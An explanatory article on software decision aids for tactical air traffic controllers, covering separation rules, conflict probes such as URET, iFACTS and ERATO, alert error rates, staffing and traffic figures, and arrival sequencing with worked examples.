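# AI decision aids for tactical air traffic control

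## What a tactical controller does and where software can help

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart and put them in a workable order, mostly by giving pilots instructions over the radio. A decision aid is software that helps with this work. It may warn that two flights will come too close in eight minutes, suggest a change of heading that avoids this, propose a landing order, or estimate how much more traffic a controller can take on. Some of these aids are in daily use and do little more than geometric calculations on predicted flight paths. Others are experimental AI agents that have controlled simulated traffic on their own.

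Most of these aids serve the tactical controller, who gives instructions to the aircraft in one sector (a block of airspace with fixed sides, floor and ceiling) and is responsible for keeping them apart. Tactical controllers work for an air navigation service provider, the body that runs air traffic control in a country or region, such as NATS in the UK or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Much of the research comes from SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, and from NASA, whose aeronautics laboratories have built and tested controller tools for decades.

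### One flight from runway to runway

A tower controller clears the flight to take off. An approach controller steers it away from the airport and up past the arriving traffic. Area (en-route) controllers then handle the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent, each for as long as the aircraft is in their sector. Near the destination, another approach controller turns it into line for the runway, and another tower controller clears it to land. In the United States, these controllers work in towers, terminal radar approach control facilities (TRACONs) and en-route centres (National Research Council, *Flight to the Future*, 1997).

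According to SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, area controllers mainly find and solve conflicts, while tower and approach controllers mostly put traffic in sequence. An area controller can deliver several aircraft to the same exit point at the same time by keeping them at different levels, which isn't possible at a runway threshold.

An en-route sector usually has two controllers. The planner agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave, and the tactical controller (the "executive" in some countries) talks to the pilots. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* describes the telephone as the planner's main tool and the microphone as the tactical controller's. The two normally have equal authority, and each watches for the other's mistakes. Europe's SESAR Joint Undertaking has also developed a way for one planner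 to support two tactical controllers in different sectors.

SKYbrary gives an example in which a flight is due to enter a sector at 32,000 feet and its pilot wants to cruise at 40,000. Before it arrives, the planner sees that another aircraft already at 40,000 feet will leave the sector by the same point, so the planner sets 38,000 feet as the exit level. A third aircraft will cross the route at 36,000 feet, so the planner advises the tactical controller to stop the climb at 34,000 for now. The pilot calls in, and the tactical controller clears the flight to 34,000. A few minutes later, the flight is climbing fast enough to get above the crossing traffic in time. The controllers discuss this, and the tactical controller asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep up that rate. The pilot says it can, and the tactical controller clears it to 38,000. Meanwhile, the planner has phoned the next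 sector and obtained a short cut, which lets the flight reach 40,000 feet sooner.

A computer with a good model of the aircraft should be better than a person at calculating whether the climbing aircraft will get above the crossing traffic in time. The decision to ask the next sector for a favour is harder to reduce to a calculation.

The planner and tactical controller have slightly different tasks at either end of the flight. For a departure, the planner agrees the level at which the aircraft will come up from the approach unit, and the tactical controller finds room for the climb. For an arrival, the planner agrees the handover level and the tactical controller brings the aircraft down to it, sometimes to meet a set time. Metering means giving each aircraft a time to cross a point, so that the runway is neither overloaded nor idle. It can affect flights a long way from the airport. EUROCONTROL,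 the European air traffic management agency, runs a centre at Maastricht that controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. In 2025 the centre handled 27,000 requests to adjust the speed of flights bound for Heathrow, Gatwick, Amsterdam and Paris, in order to reduce the time they spent circling on arrival (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

### Separation and ensured separation

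A clearance is an instruction or permission that a controller gives to an aircraft, such as a new heading, level, speed or route. Its main purpose is to preserve the separation minimum, the least distance the rules allow between two aircraft. In en-route airspace this is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum, and controllers deal with conflicts throughout the day. An actual breach, called a loss of separation, is a safety incident.

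Five miles is not much at airliner speeds, which a NATS (2015) article by one of its area controllers puts at up to 500 knots over the ground. Two aircraft flying head-on at 500 knots close at nearly 17 nautical miles a minute, so two minutes before they lose separation they are still about 38 miles apart. If one aircraft is following another and flying 20 knots faster, the gap shrinks by only a mile every three minutes. Controllers and their tools therefore measure in time as much as in distance. A tool's look-ahead time is how far into the future it predicts. The longer that time, the more error the wind, the rate of climb and the pilot's reaction time can add to the prediction.

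Good controllers do more than keep aircraft outside the separation minimum. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method NATS teaches its trainees, called ensured separation, which tries to guarantee the minimum even if the controller issues no further instructions. The first clearance in SKYbrary's example did this, because if the radio had failed, the aircraft would have levelled off at 34,000 feet, 2,000 feet below the crossing traffic. The second clearance depended on the aircraft's rate of climb, which the controller checked with the pilot first.

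A trainee can finish an exercise without any loss of separation and still get a poor mark for safety if the instructor saw that some aircraft stayed apart only because of a later correction. Likewise, software that checks only whether predicted paths stay five miles apart can pass that check and still control traffic in a way that no instructor would accept.

### Layers of protection

Several layers stand between a busy sky and a collision, and each works on a shorter timescale than the one before.

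| Layer | Time ahead | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Hours | Staff delay or reroute flights, mostly before take-off, so that no sector receives too many |
| Planning | About 20 minutes | The planner controller agrees entry and exit conditions and looks for conflicts |
| Tactical control | Minutes | The tactical controller issues clearances |
| Short-term conflict alert | About two minutes | Ground software warns the controller that aircraft are about to lose separation |
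| On-board collision avoidance | Under a minute | Equipment in the cockpit tells the pilots to climb or descend |

Decision aids for tactical controllers mainly support planning and tactical control. iFACTS, a NATS tool, covers the next 18 minutes, or 150 nautical miles at 500 knots. Arrival tools cover a somewhat longer period. Workload predictions also help with flow management, because supervisors can use them to decide when to split a sector in two.

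The last two layers are safety nets for cases the earlier ones missed, and they leave little time to think. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes the January 2025 collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people. Warnings appeared on the tower's screens at least 20 seconds before the collision, and the controllers tried to notify both aircraft. The on-board system, TCAS, works without the controller. It is very successful, but it gives false alarms when aircraft fly close together. A successor, ACAS X, is designed to reduce them.

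Controllers' experience with conflict alerts is relevant to newer aids. Writing in Stuff, a University of Warwick professor who interviewed controllers about AI quotes one who remembered colleagues being nervous when the alert was introduced. The controller recalled that they soon learned it was right "98% of the time, or whatever", and learned to recognise the situations in which it was wrong. Learning to recognise those situations takes time on the job, so controllers will not yet be able to do so when a tool is new.

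### Which part of the work the machine does

The tactical controller's work has four parts. The controller notices that something needs attention, decides what to do, instructs the pilot, and checks that the aircraft complies and that the solution is working. The parts overlap, since a controller checks one climb while looking for the next conflict.

The level of automation is how much of this work the machine does. A conflict probe, which compares predicted flight paths and lists conflicts several minutes ahead, takes over some of the noticing. A tool that offers an advisory, a specific action that the controller may accept or reject, does part of the deciding. If the controller accepts with a click and the clearance goes to the cockpit by datalink, as a text message, the machine also does part of the instructing. At the highest level, the software does all four parts for some or all of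 the aircraft and a person supervises. A tool's level of automation can also differ from one part to another. For example, software that checks every aircraft against its clearance but never suggests anything is highly automated for checking but does no deciding.

Carvell and colleagues write that the support tools now in operation identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. That is generally true for en-route conflicts, but not for arrivals, where sequencing tools have long proposed landing orders and times.

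Tools called "AI" can differ in their level of automation and in how they work. Three methods are common. In the oldest, people write rules, such as "if two aircraft are on crossing tracks and one is climbing, stop the climb below the other". The second is optimisation, in which software searches many possible plans for the one that best meets a goal, such as the shortest total distance flown, within limits such as the separation minimum. The third is machine learning, in which software learns a method from examples or from trial and error in a simulator, without anyone writing down the rules.

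Many aids labelled as AI use rules or optimisation rather than a learned model. Carvell and colleagues tested two "AI agents", one that follows a decision tree drawn from interviews with experts and one that is an optimiser. The method affects what can go wrong. An engineer can read a rule and correct it, though traffic may produce a case that the rules don't cover. An optimiser may find a plan that is efficient but looks strange to the controller who has to approve it. It may be hard to say why a learned model gave a particular answer, and controllers in the Warwick interviews raised this worry about "black boxes".

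### How researchers test the aids

The cheapest test is a fast-time simulation, in which a computer runs through many hours of traffic at high speed, using simple assumptions in place of the controller and the pilots. This can measure how often an algorithm finds a solution and how much extra distance the aircraft fly, but not whether a controller would have taken the advice.

To learn how controllers work with a decision aid, researchers need a human-in-the-loop trial, in which real controllers use the tool to manage traffic. Usually the traffic is simulated and "pseudo-pilots" in another room answer the radio. The researchers count losses of separation and clearances, record which advisories the controllers accept, and ask them to rate their workload, meaning the mental effort the traffic demands. Such trials tend to be small because qualified controllers are scarce and expensive, and everyone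 taking part knows that no one can get hurt. The tests by Carvell and colleagues are also called human-in-the-loop, but in them the software controlled the traffic while human instructors watched and graded it. Those tests therefore measure the software's competence and provide little evidence about how controllers work with an aid.

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live traffic data but its output never reaches the aircraft. It has to cope with real winds, late changes of plan and faulty data. But nobody acts on its advice, so shadow mode can't show how that advice would have affected the traffic. Only live operation can show this, and there it can be hard to separate the tool's effect from that of new procedures, extra staff or a summer with less traffic.

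### Traffic and staffing

Providers want these aids because they have to handle more flights and have trouble finding controllers. How much each problem matters varies from place to place.

European air traffic has recovered from the pandemic and is growing slowly. In its spring forecast, EUROCONTROL (2026) counted 11.05 million flights in 2025, about as many as in 2019, and expected about 12.8 million in 2032, with a range from 11.2 to 14.5 million. War in the Middle East has since slowed growth. AIN's *Geopolitical Conflict Prompts Eurocontrol to Cut Traffic Growth Forecast* (2026) reports that in November the agency lowered its growth forecast for 2026 from 2.7% to 1.7%. The summer was still the busiest on record, at 35,959 flights a day, according to Euronews' *Europe saw record number of summer flights despite Middle East war* (2026).

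When a sector cannot take more traffic, flow management holds flights back. In 2025, the resulting en-route delay averaged 1.7 minutes per flight, against a European target of 0.9 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). EUROCONTROL (2025) attributed 70% of en-route delay in one week of November 2025 to control capacity and staffing, and only 12% to weather. In one week of June 2026, France was a major source of delay, which EUROCONTROL (2026) attributed to limited capacity, staff shortages and problems with the move to a new system, 4-FLIGHT. Introducing new software can therefore reduce capacity at first, even if it later increases it.

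Delay can fall, however, even when traffic does not. By early July 2026, en-route delay was down 19.4% from a year earlier, although traffic was up 1.0%. EUROCONTROL (2026) credits coordination between providers and revised flow procedures. Orban (2026) reports that the Maastricht centre handled 842,259 flights between May and September, about the same as a year earlier, with less than half the delay.

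Traffic growth explains less in the United States. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, from the FAA, shows traffic 16% below its 2000 level and the total number of controllers, including trainees, only 3% below. The FAA is short of fully certified controllers, with about 11,000 in April 2026 against a target of 12,563. Overtime cost $259 million in fiscal year 2025, up from $140 million in 2019. The target is also open to argument. It replaced one of 14,633 that the FAA had drawn up with the controllers' union, which told reporters it had no part in the new one, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*.

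The FAA took on a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal year 2026, but Daleo (2026) notes in *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains* that the number of certified controllers was still hundreds short of the target in August. Training takes two to three years, and the FAA expected to lose 743 people at its academy in 2026, about a third of that year's planned hires. John (2026) points out in *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* that the FAA may hire only US citizens, so it cannot recruit abroad as some other countries do.

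The FAA's plan includes better scheduling, a cheaper remedy than AI. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift controlling traffic, and local managers draw up the rosters by hand. The agency calculates that better scheduling could raise the four hours to more than five, and that this alone would make up the shortfall.

Changing the roster cannot relieve a single full sector, because each sector normally has one tactical controller. To put more controllers on the same traffic, a provider has to divide the airspace into smaller sectors. That means more handovers and less time to solve a conflict before the aircraft leaves the sector. An aid that let one controller safely handle more aircraft would avoid the need for smaller sectors.

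## Conflict detection tools in daily use: URET and iFACTS

The FAA planned an aid of this kind more than forty years ago. Its Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) programme aimed to let controllers cover larger sectors by giving the routine work to a computer. *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) described the full system. The computer would take the route and climb profile each crew asked for, project every flight 10 to 30 minutes ahead, and remove any conflicts by changing the flight plans as little as possible. It would then compose the clearances, send them to the cockpit by datalink or synthetic voice, and register the pilots' acknowledgements. The controller would manage the system and step in when a situation needed human judgement.

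Much of the argument for AERA was about fuel. The preferred cruising altitude for flights from New York to Washington was 24,000 to 26,000 feet, but until shortly before 1981 standing procedures held them at 16,000 or 17,000, where they burned 7 to 8% more fuel. Such procedures kept whole streams of traffic apart because controllers had no time to coordinate each flight. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis calculated that, without restrictions on either stream, flights on one restricted airway in the Northeast would have conflicted with the traffic above only 1% of the time, so the airspace had room for them.

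### Why controllers got a conflict probe

AERA never reached controllers in this form. Nelson (2024), a former engineer at MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that developed AERA for the FAA, recalls the programme in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*. In 1985 the FAA expected the first phase to be running in 1993 and the other two by 2000. All three depended on new computers, the Advanced Automation System, which Congress cancelled in 1994 as the estimated cost rose to about $3 billion. Nelson's team had calculated that the benefits to airlines would far outweigh the cost, but that the FAA would save nothing. He thinks Congress looked at the budget and disregarded the wider benefit, though he says his former colleagues never agreed on what went wrong.

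*Back To The Future*, a retrospective from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), links the project to the 1981 strike, after which President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. In this account, the final phase, AERA 3, would have replaced "pesky and disruptive" controllers with machines. But the strike did not start the programme, since Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis published their concept in March 1981 and the strike began in August. It may well have made automation more attractive to the government.

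The only AERA function that Nelson knew was in operation by 2011 was a flight plan probe. A probe is much easier to introduce than the full system. AERA had to keep aircraft safe even if an entire control centre failed, and Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis proposed to do this by continuously storing back-up clearances at neighbouring facilities. If a conflict probe fails, the controller loses a warning list but still issues all the clearances and knows where each aircraft is going. A probe also needs no datalink and can run on a processor attached to the existing computers.

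MITRE installed its probe, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), at the Indianapolis en-route centre in 1996 and later at Memphis. The FAA then extended it to other centres and eventually built its functions into ERAM, the main computer system for en-route control.

### How a probe finds a conflict

A probe begins by predicting where each aircraft will go. The flight plan gives the route and intended level, and a model of the aircraft type gives likely speeds and rates of climb. The software uses the wind forecast to convert airspeed into ground speed. Radar then shows whether the aircraft is flying as predicted. Rozen (2001), in *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)*, explains that URET surrounds each predicted position with a box, which is smaller for aircraft with more accurate navigation equipment. When radar shows an aircraft outside its box,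 the software recalculates the path.

The next step is to find how close each pair of aircraft will come. For two aircraft in level flight at constant speed and heading, let r be the position of B relative to A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. After a time t, the square of the distance between them is r·r + 2t(r·v) + t²(v·v). Plotted against time this is a parabola, and its lowest point gives the time of closest approach:

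t* = −(r·v)/(v·v)

Adding the relative movement up to that time gives the miss distance:

d = |r + v t*|

If the time comes out negative, the aircraft are already moving apart.

Suppose A is flying east at 480 knots. B is at the same level, 40 nautical miles east and 30 south of A, and is flying north at 450 knots. With east and north as the two axes, r is (40, −30) and v is (−480, 450). Then r·v is −32,700 and v·v is 432,900, so the closest approach comes after 0.0755 hours, or 4.5 minutes. B is then 3.7 miles east and 4.0 miles north of A, so they are 5.5 miles apart.

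Finally, the probe compares the result with a threshold. With the usual minimum of 5 miles, the two aircraft pass safely. But if B is actually flying at 440 knots, the miss distance is 4.9 miles and the pair is in conflict. A slightly wrong wind forecast could easily produce this 10-knot error, which is about 2% of B's speed. The resulting position error grows with time, from three-quarters of a mile after 4.5 minutes to 3.3 miles after 20.

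Real probes have to repeat this check along paths that turn, climb and descend, and compare heights as well as horizontal distances. The short-term conflict alert is simpler. The American version projects each aircraft's present speed and heading two or three minutes ahead, according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012). The probe also uses the flight plan and the cleared route, so it can account for a turn that the aircraft has not yet begun.

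### False and missed alerts

If the software in the example uses a speed of 450 knots for B when B is really flying at 440, it misses a conflict. If the two speeds are reversed, it gives a false alert. Raising the threshold from 5 miles to 8 would catch nearly all the conflicts that speed errors hide, but the list would also include many pairs of aircraft that would never come within 5 miles of each other.

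URET deals with this partly by using two colours of alert. A red alert means the predicted paths themselves come within 5 miles, and a yellow one means the paths stay farther apart but the boxes around the aircraft come too close. URET also shows likely conflicts at once, up to 20 minutes ahead, but delays unlikely ones because later radar data may show that they were never real. Rozen reports that this delay cut nuisance alerts by about a third.

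Testing a conflict probe on real traffic is difficult because controllers have already prevented almost all the conflicts. Rozen, who worked at MITRE, took five hours of recorded traffic from each of two days, with more than 5,000 flights in each sample, and measured how far the aircraft strayed from URET's predictions. He used those errors to calculate how often URET would misjudge pairs of aircraft passing at various distances. The warning time for red alerts averaged about 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of around 5 minutes, so some alerts gave much less warning.

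The missed-alert rates depend on how close the aircraft would come, and on how late an alert may arrive before it counts as missed:

| Actual closest distance | No alert 5 minutes before | No alert 1 minute before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | 0.4–0.6% | 0.01–0.03% |
| 3 miles | 1.7–2.2% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 5 miles | 5.6–6.6% | 1.4–1.9% |

So the probe was least likely to miss the most dangerous encounters. A pair that would pass 5.01 miles apart had about a 50% chance of setting off a false alert, which fell to about 1% for a pair passing at 15 miles. A probe that nearly always reports pairs passing at 4.9 miles will inevitably report many passing at 5.1, and most controllers would want to know about those anyway.

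However, a controller cannot work out from these rates alone what share of the listed conflicts are real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a shift 20 pairs of aircraft would come within 5 miles if nobody acted, and another 200 would pass between 5 and 15 miles apart. A probe that reports 95% of the 20 and 15% of the 200 will list 19 real conflicts and 30 false ones. Most of its alerts are false even though it classifies most pairs correctly. The problem is common to any alarm for a rare event.

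Rozen's alert rates also leave out errors in predicted height, and height is hardest to predict during a climb. The rate of climb depends on temperature, how the crew chooses to fly, and the aircraft's weight, which the ground system often doesn't have. If the software predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and the aircraft climbs at 1,500, after five minutes it will be 2,500 feet below the prediction, two and a half times the vertical minimum. The software can allow for this by treating a large band of levels as occupied, but this causes more false alerts.

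The aircraft's own flight computer has better information. In April 2019, controllers in Sofia demonstrated a prototype from Airbus Defence and Space and Bulgaria's air navigation service provider that uses the path calculated on board, which the aircraft transmits to the ground. The SESAR Joint Undertaking called the validation a success before the full assessment was complete, and its announcement includes no accuracy figures.

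A better aircraft model will not help if the software lacks the clearances the controller has given the pilot. When a controller turns a flight by radio without entering the new heading, the probe keeps predicting the old route until radar shows the change. Rozen found that the number of clearances entered into the computer had an especially strong effect on his results.

### Testing a clearance before giving it

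The same calculation can check a clearance before the controller issues it. The controller enters a possible new route, level or speed, and the software predicts the resulting path and compares it with all the others. This is called "what-if" probing, or trial planning in URET.

In the example, the controller might consider turning B by 10 degrees. Turning right increases the miss distance from 5.5 to 9.5 miles (ignoring the few seconds the turn takes), or to 8.8 miles if B is 10 knots slower than expected. Turning left reduces the miss distance to 1.4 miles. An experienced controller would see which way to turn B without help, but would find it harder to see whether turning right brings B too close to a third aircraft ten minutes later. The software checks for this as well.

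NATS (2015) gives the example of a controller using iFACTS to explore a level before clearing an aircraft to it. This would have helped the tactical controller in the earlier SKYbrary example, who was wondering whether a climbing flight would get above the crossing traffic. But what-if probing checks only the options the controller thinks of. AERA would have searched for a solution itself, as NASA's later resolution algorithm does.

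### How American controllers used the probe

By May 2001, URET had been used for almost a million sector hours at Indianapolis and Memphis, where it was available 22 hours a day. Rozen reports that controllers in formal evaluations considered its alerts reliable and the tool useful, but he gives no measurements of workload or of how many more aircraft a sector could take.

Eleven years later, Rein and colleagues, working for the FAA's human factors branch, gave a less favourable account. They wrote that controllers generally thought the probe produced too many false or nuisance alerts. The red or yellow number for each aircraft's predicted conflicts also appeared only on the planner's display, not on the tactical controller's radar display. A controller working both positions alone, with nobody else to look for conflicts, would look at the planner's screen very little or not at all, particularly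 in heavy traffic.

The FAA considered putting the alerts on the radar display, but worried that frequent false alerts would distract controllers. Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies of people working with imperfect automation and estimated that an aid does more good than harm when it is correct more than 65% of the time. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, and the studies were not specifically about conflict probes.

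Whether ERAM's probe passed depended on the scoring method. It easily beat 65% if it got credit for every pair of aircraft it had correctly left off the list, but fell below even 39% without that credit. Most aircraft are nowhere near each other, so a probe can score very well just by not listing them, which doesn't help the controller. Rein and colleagues concluded that controllers would have to say which encounters should count.

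*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) reports a later trial in which eight controllers worked a busy sector in 12 sessions, with the conflict probe either on the planner's display alone or on both the planner's and radar displays. The controllers used the probe only when it was on the radar display, where it improved their performance, especially with a revised algorithm. They found the older algorithm's many yellow alerts a nuisance but still wanted some information about near misses.

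A technical fault in the experiment left the alert settings unchanged between conditions, so the controllers spent more time than intended with an unreliable probe. They used it anyway, which suggests that its position on the screen had put controllers off at least as much as its inaccuracy. A simulator study of eight people isn't enough to settle this, but moving the alerts looks like a cheaper improvement than perfecting the wind forecast.

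### iFACTS and the British figures

NATS aimed iFACTS (interim Future Area Control Tools Support) at the tactical controller from the start. The tool looks for conflicts and warns the controller when an aircraft is not following its clearance. FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts* quotes NATS calling it "the biggest change in air traffic control since radar". NATS promised it for the winter of 2008–09 but did not introduce it at its Swanwick centre until 2011.

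In 2013, NATS reported that iFACTS had increased airspace capacity by an average of 15% in the previous year, and by as much as 40% in some sectors, without extra operational staff or redesigned routes. Delay attributable to NATS averaged 1.4 seconds per flight in 2012, the lowest since its records began in the mid-1990s.

These are large gains for a tool that only gives information. Capacity here means the number of aircraft the provider is willing to send into a sector, so a 15% rise means NATS judged that its controllers could handle 15% more aircraft. NATS says the tools let them do this "comfortably and safely", but its account includes no workload measurements and no comparison with similar sectors that lacked the tool. The delay figure is weaker evidence, since delay also depends on traffic and staffing. The capacity rise is harder to attribute to other causes, because NATS had not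 changed the routes or the number of staff.

### Medium-term conflict detection and ERATO

Elsewhere in Europe, such tools are called medium-term conflict detection. The planner normally uses them to check flights before they enter the sector, while tools for the tactical controller look less far ahead and follow the aircraft's latest clearance more closely. In Flight International, Kelly described an early trial at Malmö, Sweden, where a planner and a tactical controller shadowed the team working the real traffic. A display listed possible conflicts by time and predicted minimum distance. Another window showed the flights from the side, with any other aircraft that might block a solution. The planner could solve the problem or pass it to the tactical controller.

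France's version, ERATO (En-Route Air Traffic Organizer), can also filter the traffic for any flight, displaying only the aircraft that the controller needs to consider. Its filtering rules imitate how experienced controllers choose those aircraft. Another function, SEP, shows how close two aircraft will get and when, taking the wind into account. A colour indicates whether the controller can leave the pair alone, should keep watching, or needs to act.

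According to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *ERATO* (2022), SEP helps when a controller has noticed a conflict but has not done enough to solve it. The Brest centre introduced the system in December 2015. The ministry reports that breaches of the separation minimum fell, although traffic in the first nine months of 2017 was 14% higher than in the same period of 2015.

Capacity also rose. Between 2015 and 2017, the average number of aircraft that controllers handled per hour under flow limits increased by between 2% and 27% in each of the ten sectors and sector groups that the ministry lists. In one, it rose from 35 to 44. Delay was 10% lower in 2017 than in 2015.

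The ministry credits new staffing arrangements and flow measures with part of the reduction in delay, so not all of it is due to ERATO. The years also leave out the worst of the transition. Brest had serious technical problems soon after the switch, which postponed planned capacity increases and disrupted traffic across the network, and delay peaked in 2016. The ministry says the 2016 move at Bordeaux, which involved airlines and neighbouring centres much earlier, went far more smoothly. ATC Network's *A Special Mention at the SES awards* puts the possible delay from such a system change at up to a million minutes.

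France has since begun replacing these systems with 4-Flight, into which it planned to integrate ERATO. FlightGlobal reported that 4-Flight had been introduced at Reims and Marseille and was due to follow at Paris, Brest and Bordeaux by 2025. The move was still contributing to delay in June 2026, according to EUROCONTROL's figures.

### The end of paper strips

For decades, controllers tracked each flight on a paper strip and wrote every new clearance on it by hand. Computers could not read the handwriting, and a conflict probe without the latest clearance will predict the wrong path. Controllers using iFACTS and ERATO therefore enter their clearances electronically, which replaces the strip and keeps the prediction up to date.

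The change took years, and its pace varied from place to place. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, says it has trained controllers on stripless systems for nearly 15 years, so the training must have started several years before Brest switched. In Britain, controllers handling traffic around London's airports kept paper strips longer than their en-route colleagues at Swanwick. When NATS replaced those strips, Airport Technology reported plans to cut traffic by 20% for the first ten days and by 10% for the rest of the changeover, to give controllers time to learn.

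Electronic entry makes new checks possible. The ministry describes an alarm at Brest that goes off when a pilot sets the wrong level. In its example, a controller clears a flight down to 38,000 feet and the crew enters 37,000 by mistake. The aircraft transmits the selected level, the ground system compares it with the clearance, and the controller can correct the error before the aircraft descends too far.

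### Who chooses the clearance

None of these tools chooses the clearance. URET can list a conflict, and iFACTS can show that a proposed level is free. ERATO comes a little closer, since one of SEP's colours means that the controller must act, but the controller still decides which of the two aircraft to move and whether to turn, climb or slow it.

In January 2026, the closest exception that Carvell and colleagues knew of was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that used hand-written rules and was not yet in service. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis had suggested an interim version of AERA that would work out a solution and compose the clearance, and the controller would decide whether to issue it. They expected to have it running before the FAA replaced its 1970s computers.

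## Arrival and departure sequencing: from NASA's laboratory to busy airports

Arrival controllers have worked with computer-generated plans since the 1990s. An arrival tool proposes a landing order and assigns each aircraft a target time, but the controller still decides how the aircraft will meet that time, usually by slowing it or sending it on a longer path.

The best-known arrival tool, the Traffic Management Advisor, set the landing order and times. NASA's Ames Research Center in California wrote it as part of a set of programs called the Center-TRACON Automation System. *Design and Operational Evaluation of the Traffic Management Advisor* (Swenson, Hoang and colleagues, 1997) describes it as a planning tool for en-route controllers and for traffic management coordinators, who manage the flow into a busy airport but don't talk to pilots. NASA and the FAA evaluated it at the Fort Worth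 en-route centre in the summer of 1996. The team had to install equipment, train staff and collect data inside a working facility, as Hoang and Swenson (1997) recall in *The Challenges of Field Testing the Traffic Management Advisor*. By 2008 the FAA had put the tool into all 20 of its en-route centres. Between 2010 and 2013 it upgraded them to a successor, Time Based Flow Management (TBFM).

### From predicted arrivals to a landing schedule

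The software begins by predicting each aircraft's path, much as a conflict probe does, to find when it would reach the runway if nobody delayed it. It then puts the aircraft in order, normally first come, first served, and gives each one a landing time. Let e₂ be the predicted time of the second aircraft, s₁ the time already given to the aircraft ahead, and g the gap the two need. The second aircraft's landing time is then

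s₂ = max(e₂, s₁ + g)

and the time it has to lose is s₂ − e₂.

Small shortfalls in the spacing between arrivals add up quickly. If aircraft in a busy period would reach the runway every 60 seconds but must land 77 seconds apart, the second must be delayed by 17 seconds, the third by 34, and the twentieth by nearly five and a half minutes.

Approach controllers work in a small airspace and can absorb only a little of this delay, so the software assigns the rest as a later crossing time at the meter fix, a point about 50 miles from the airport where en-route controllers hand over arrivals. If controllers in one sector cannot absorb their share, controllers in sectors farther back have to absorb some of it. An aircraft flying at 420 knots over the ground can lose two minutes over 100 miles by slowing to 368 knots. To lose the same time over 40 miles, it would have to slow to 311 knots, which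 may be too slow for a jet at high altitude. In that case, the controller would have to turn it off its route.

Once an aircraft is within a set flying time of the meter fix, the software freezes its place in the sequence and its scheduled time. Otherwise, a new wind estimate or another arrival could keep changing both, and a controller who had just delayed a flight by two minutes might find that it needed only a one-minute delay.

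The older method, miles-in-trail, sets a distance between successive aircraft in each stream. It needs no computer, but aircraft from two streams with perfect 10-mile gaps can still reach the merge point at the same time. Time-based metering schedules all the streams together. It works less well when arrivals cross the airspace of several centres, because each centre has to slow its own traffic for an airport that another centre serves. *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor Operational Field Test Results* reports that metering was in use for arrivals at only nine American airports when NASA tested a multi-centre version.

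### What the controller sees

In an en-route centre, a countdown on the controller's display shows how much time each aircraft still has to lose before the meter fix. A later version also calculates a speed that should bring the aircraft there on time. The guideline for en-route controllers is to deliver each flight within 60 seconds of its scheduled time, according to FAA's *Terminal Sequencing and Spacing*.

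That is accurate enough to prevent a large queue, but not for the last few miles. At 180 knots, an aircraft 60 seconds late is 3 miles behind its place, which is the full gap that many pairs of aircraft need.

NASA therefore designed a more precise display for approach controllers. A circle called a slot marker moves along the route on the radar screen, showing where the aircraft should be now. If the aircraft is ahead of its circle, it is early. Next to the aircraft, the display shows its place in the landing sequence, its runway and a suggested speed. A timeline at the side lists the expected and scheduled times of all the arrivals. The controller can see whether an aircraft is on schedule without calculating times.

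### Heavy and medium aircraft

The gap between two landings depends on their order. Every aircraft leaves wake turbulence, a pair of spinning currents of air that can roll a following aircraft, and large aircraft leave stronger wakes. Air traffic rules therefore require more room behind a heavy aircraft, especially if the next one is lighter. With simplified rules and an approach speed of 140 knots, the gaps might be:

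| Aircraft ahead | Aircraft behind | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Medium | 5 nautical miles | 129 seconds |
| Heavy | Heavy | 4 nautical miles | 103 seconds |
| Medium | Heavy or medium | 3 nautical miles | 77 seconds |

Suppose four aircraft are waiting near the airport in the order heavy, medium, heavy, medium, and any of them could land now. In that order, the last lands 334 seconds after the first. If the two medium aircraft land before the two heavy ones, that time falls to 257 seconds, because no medium aircraft has to follow a heavy one. The 77 seconds saved are enough for one more medium aircraft to land first.

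| Aircraft | Landing time in original order | Landing time after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| First heavy | 0 seconds | 154 seconds |
| First medium | 129 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Second heavy | 206 seconds | 257 seconds |
| Second medium | 334 seconds | 77 seconds |

The average wait falls from 167 to 122 seconds. A computer can find the best order for four aircraft almost instantly by trying all 24 possibilities, and optimisation methods can handle much longer queues.

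### Why first come, first served survives

The example makes reordering look better than it usually is. In a long stream, another medium aircraft will follow the last heavy one and need the 129-second gap that the new order seemed to avoid. Alternating heavy and medium aircraft takes 411 seconds for every four landings. Landing two heavy aircraft and then two medium ones takes 386, which raises the runway's capacity from about 35 aircraft an hour to 37. The time saved is 6%, compared with 23% for the group of four on its own, but this is still worth having at a full airport.

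Reordering aircraft may save no time if they have not yet formed a queue. Suppose the same four could reach the runway at 0, 60, 120 and 180 seconds. Under first come, first served, the last one still lands at 334 seconds. If the medium aircraft go first, the runway is idle for the first minute, the second medium aircraft cannot land before 180 seconds, and the last heavy one lands at 360.

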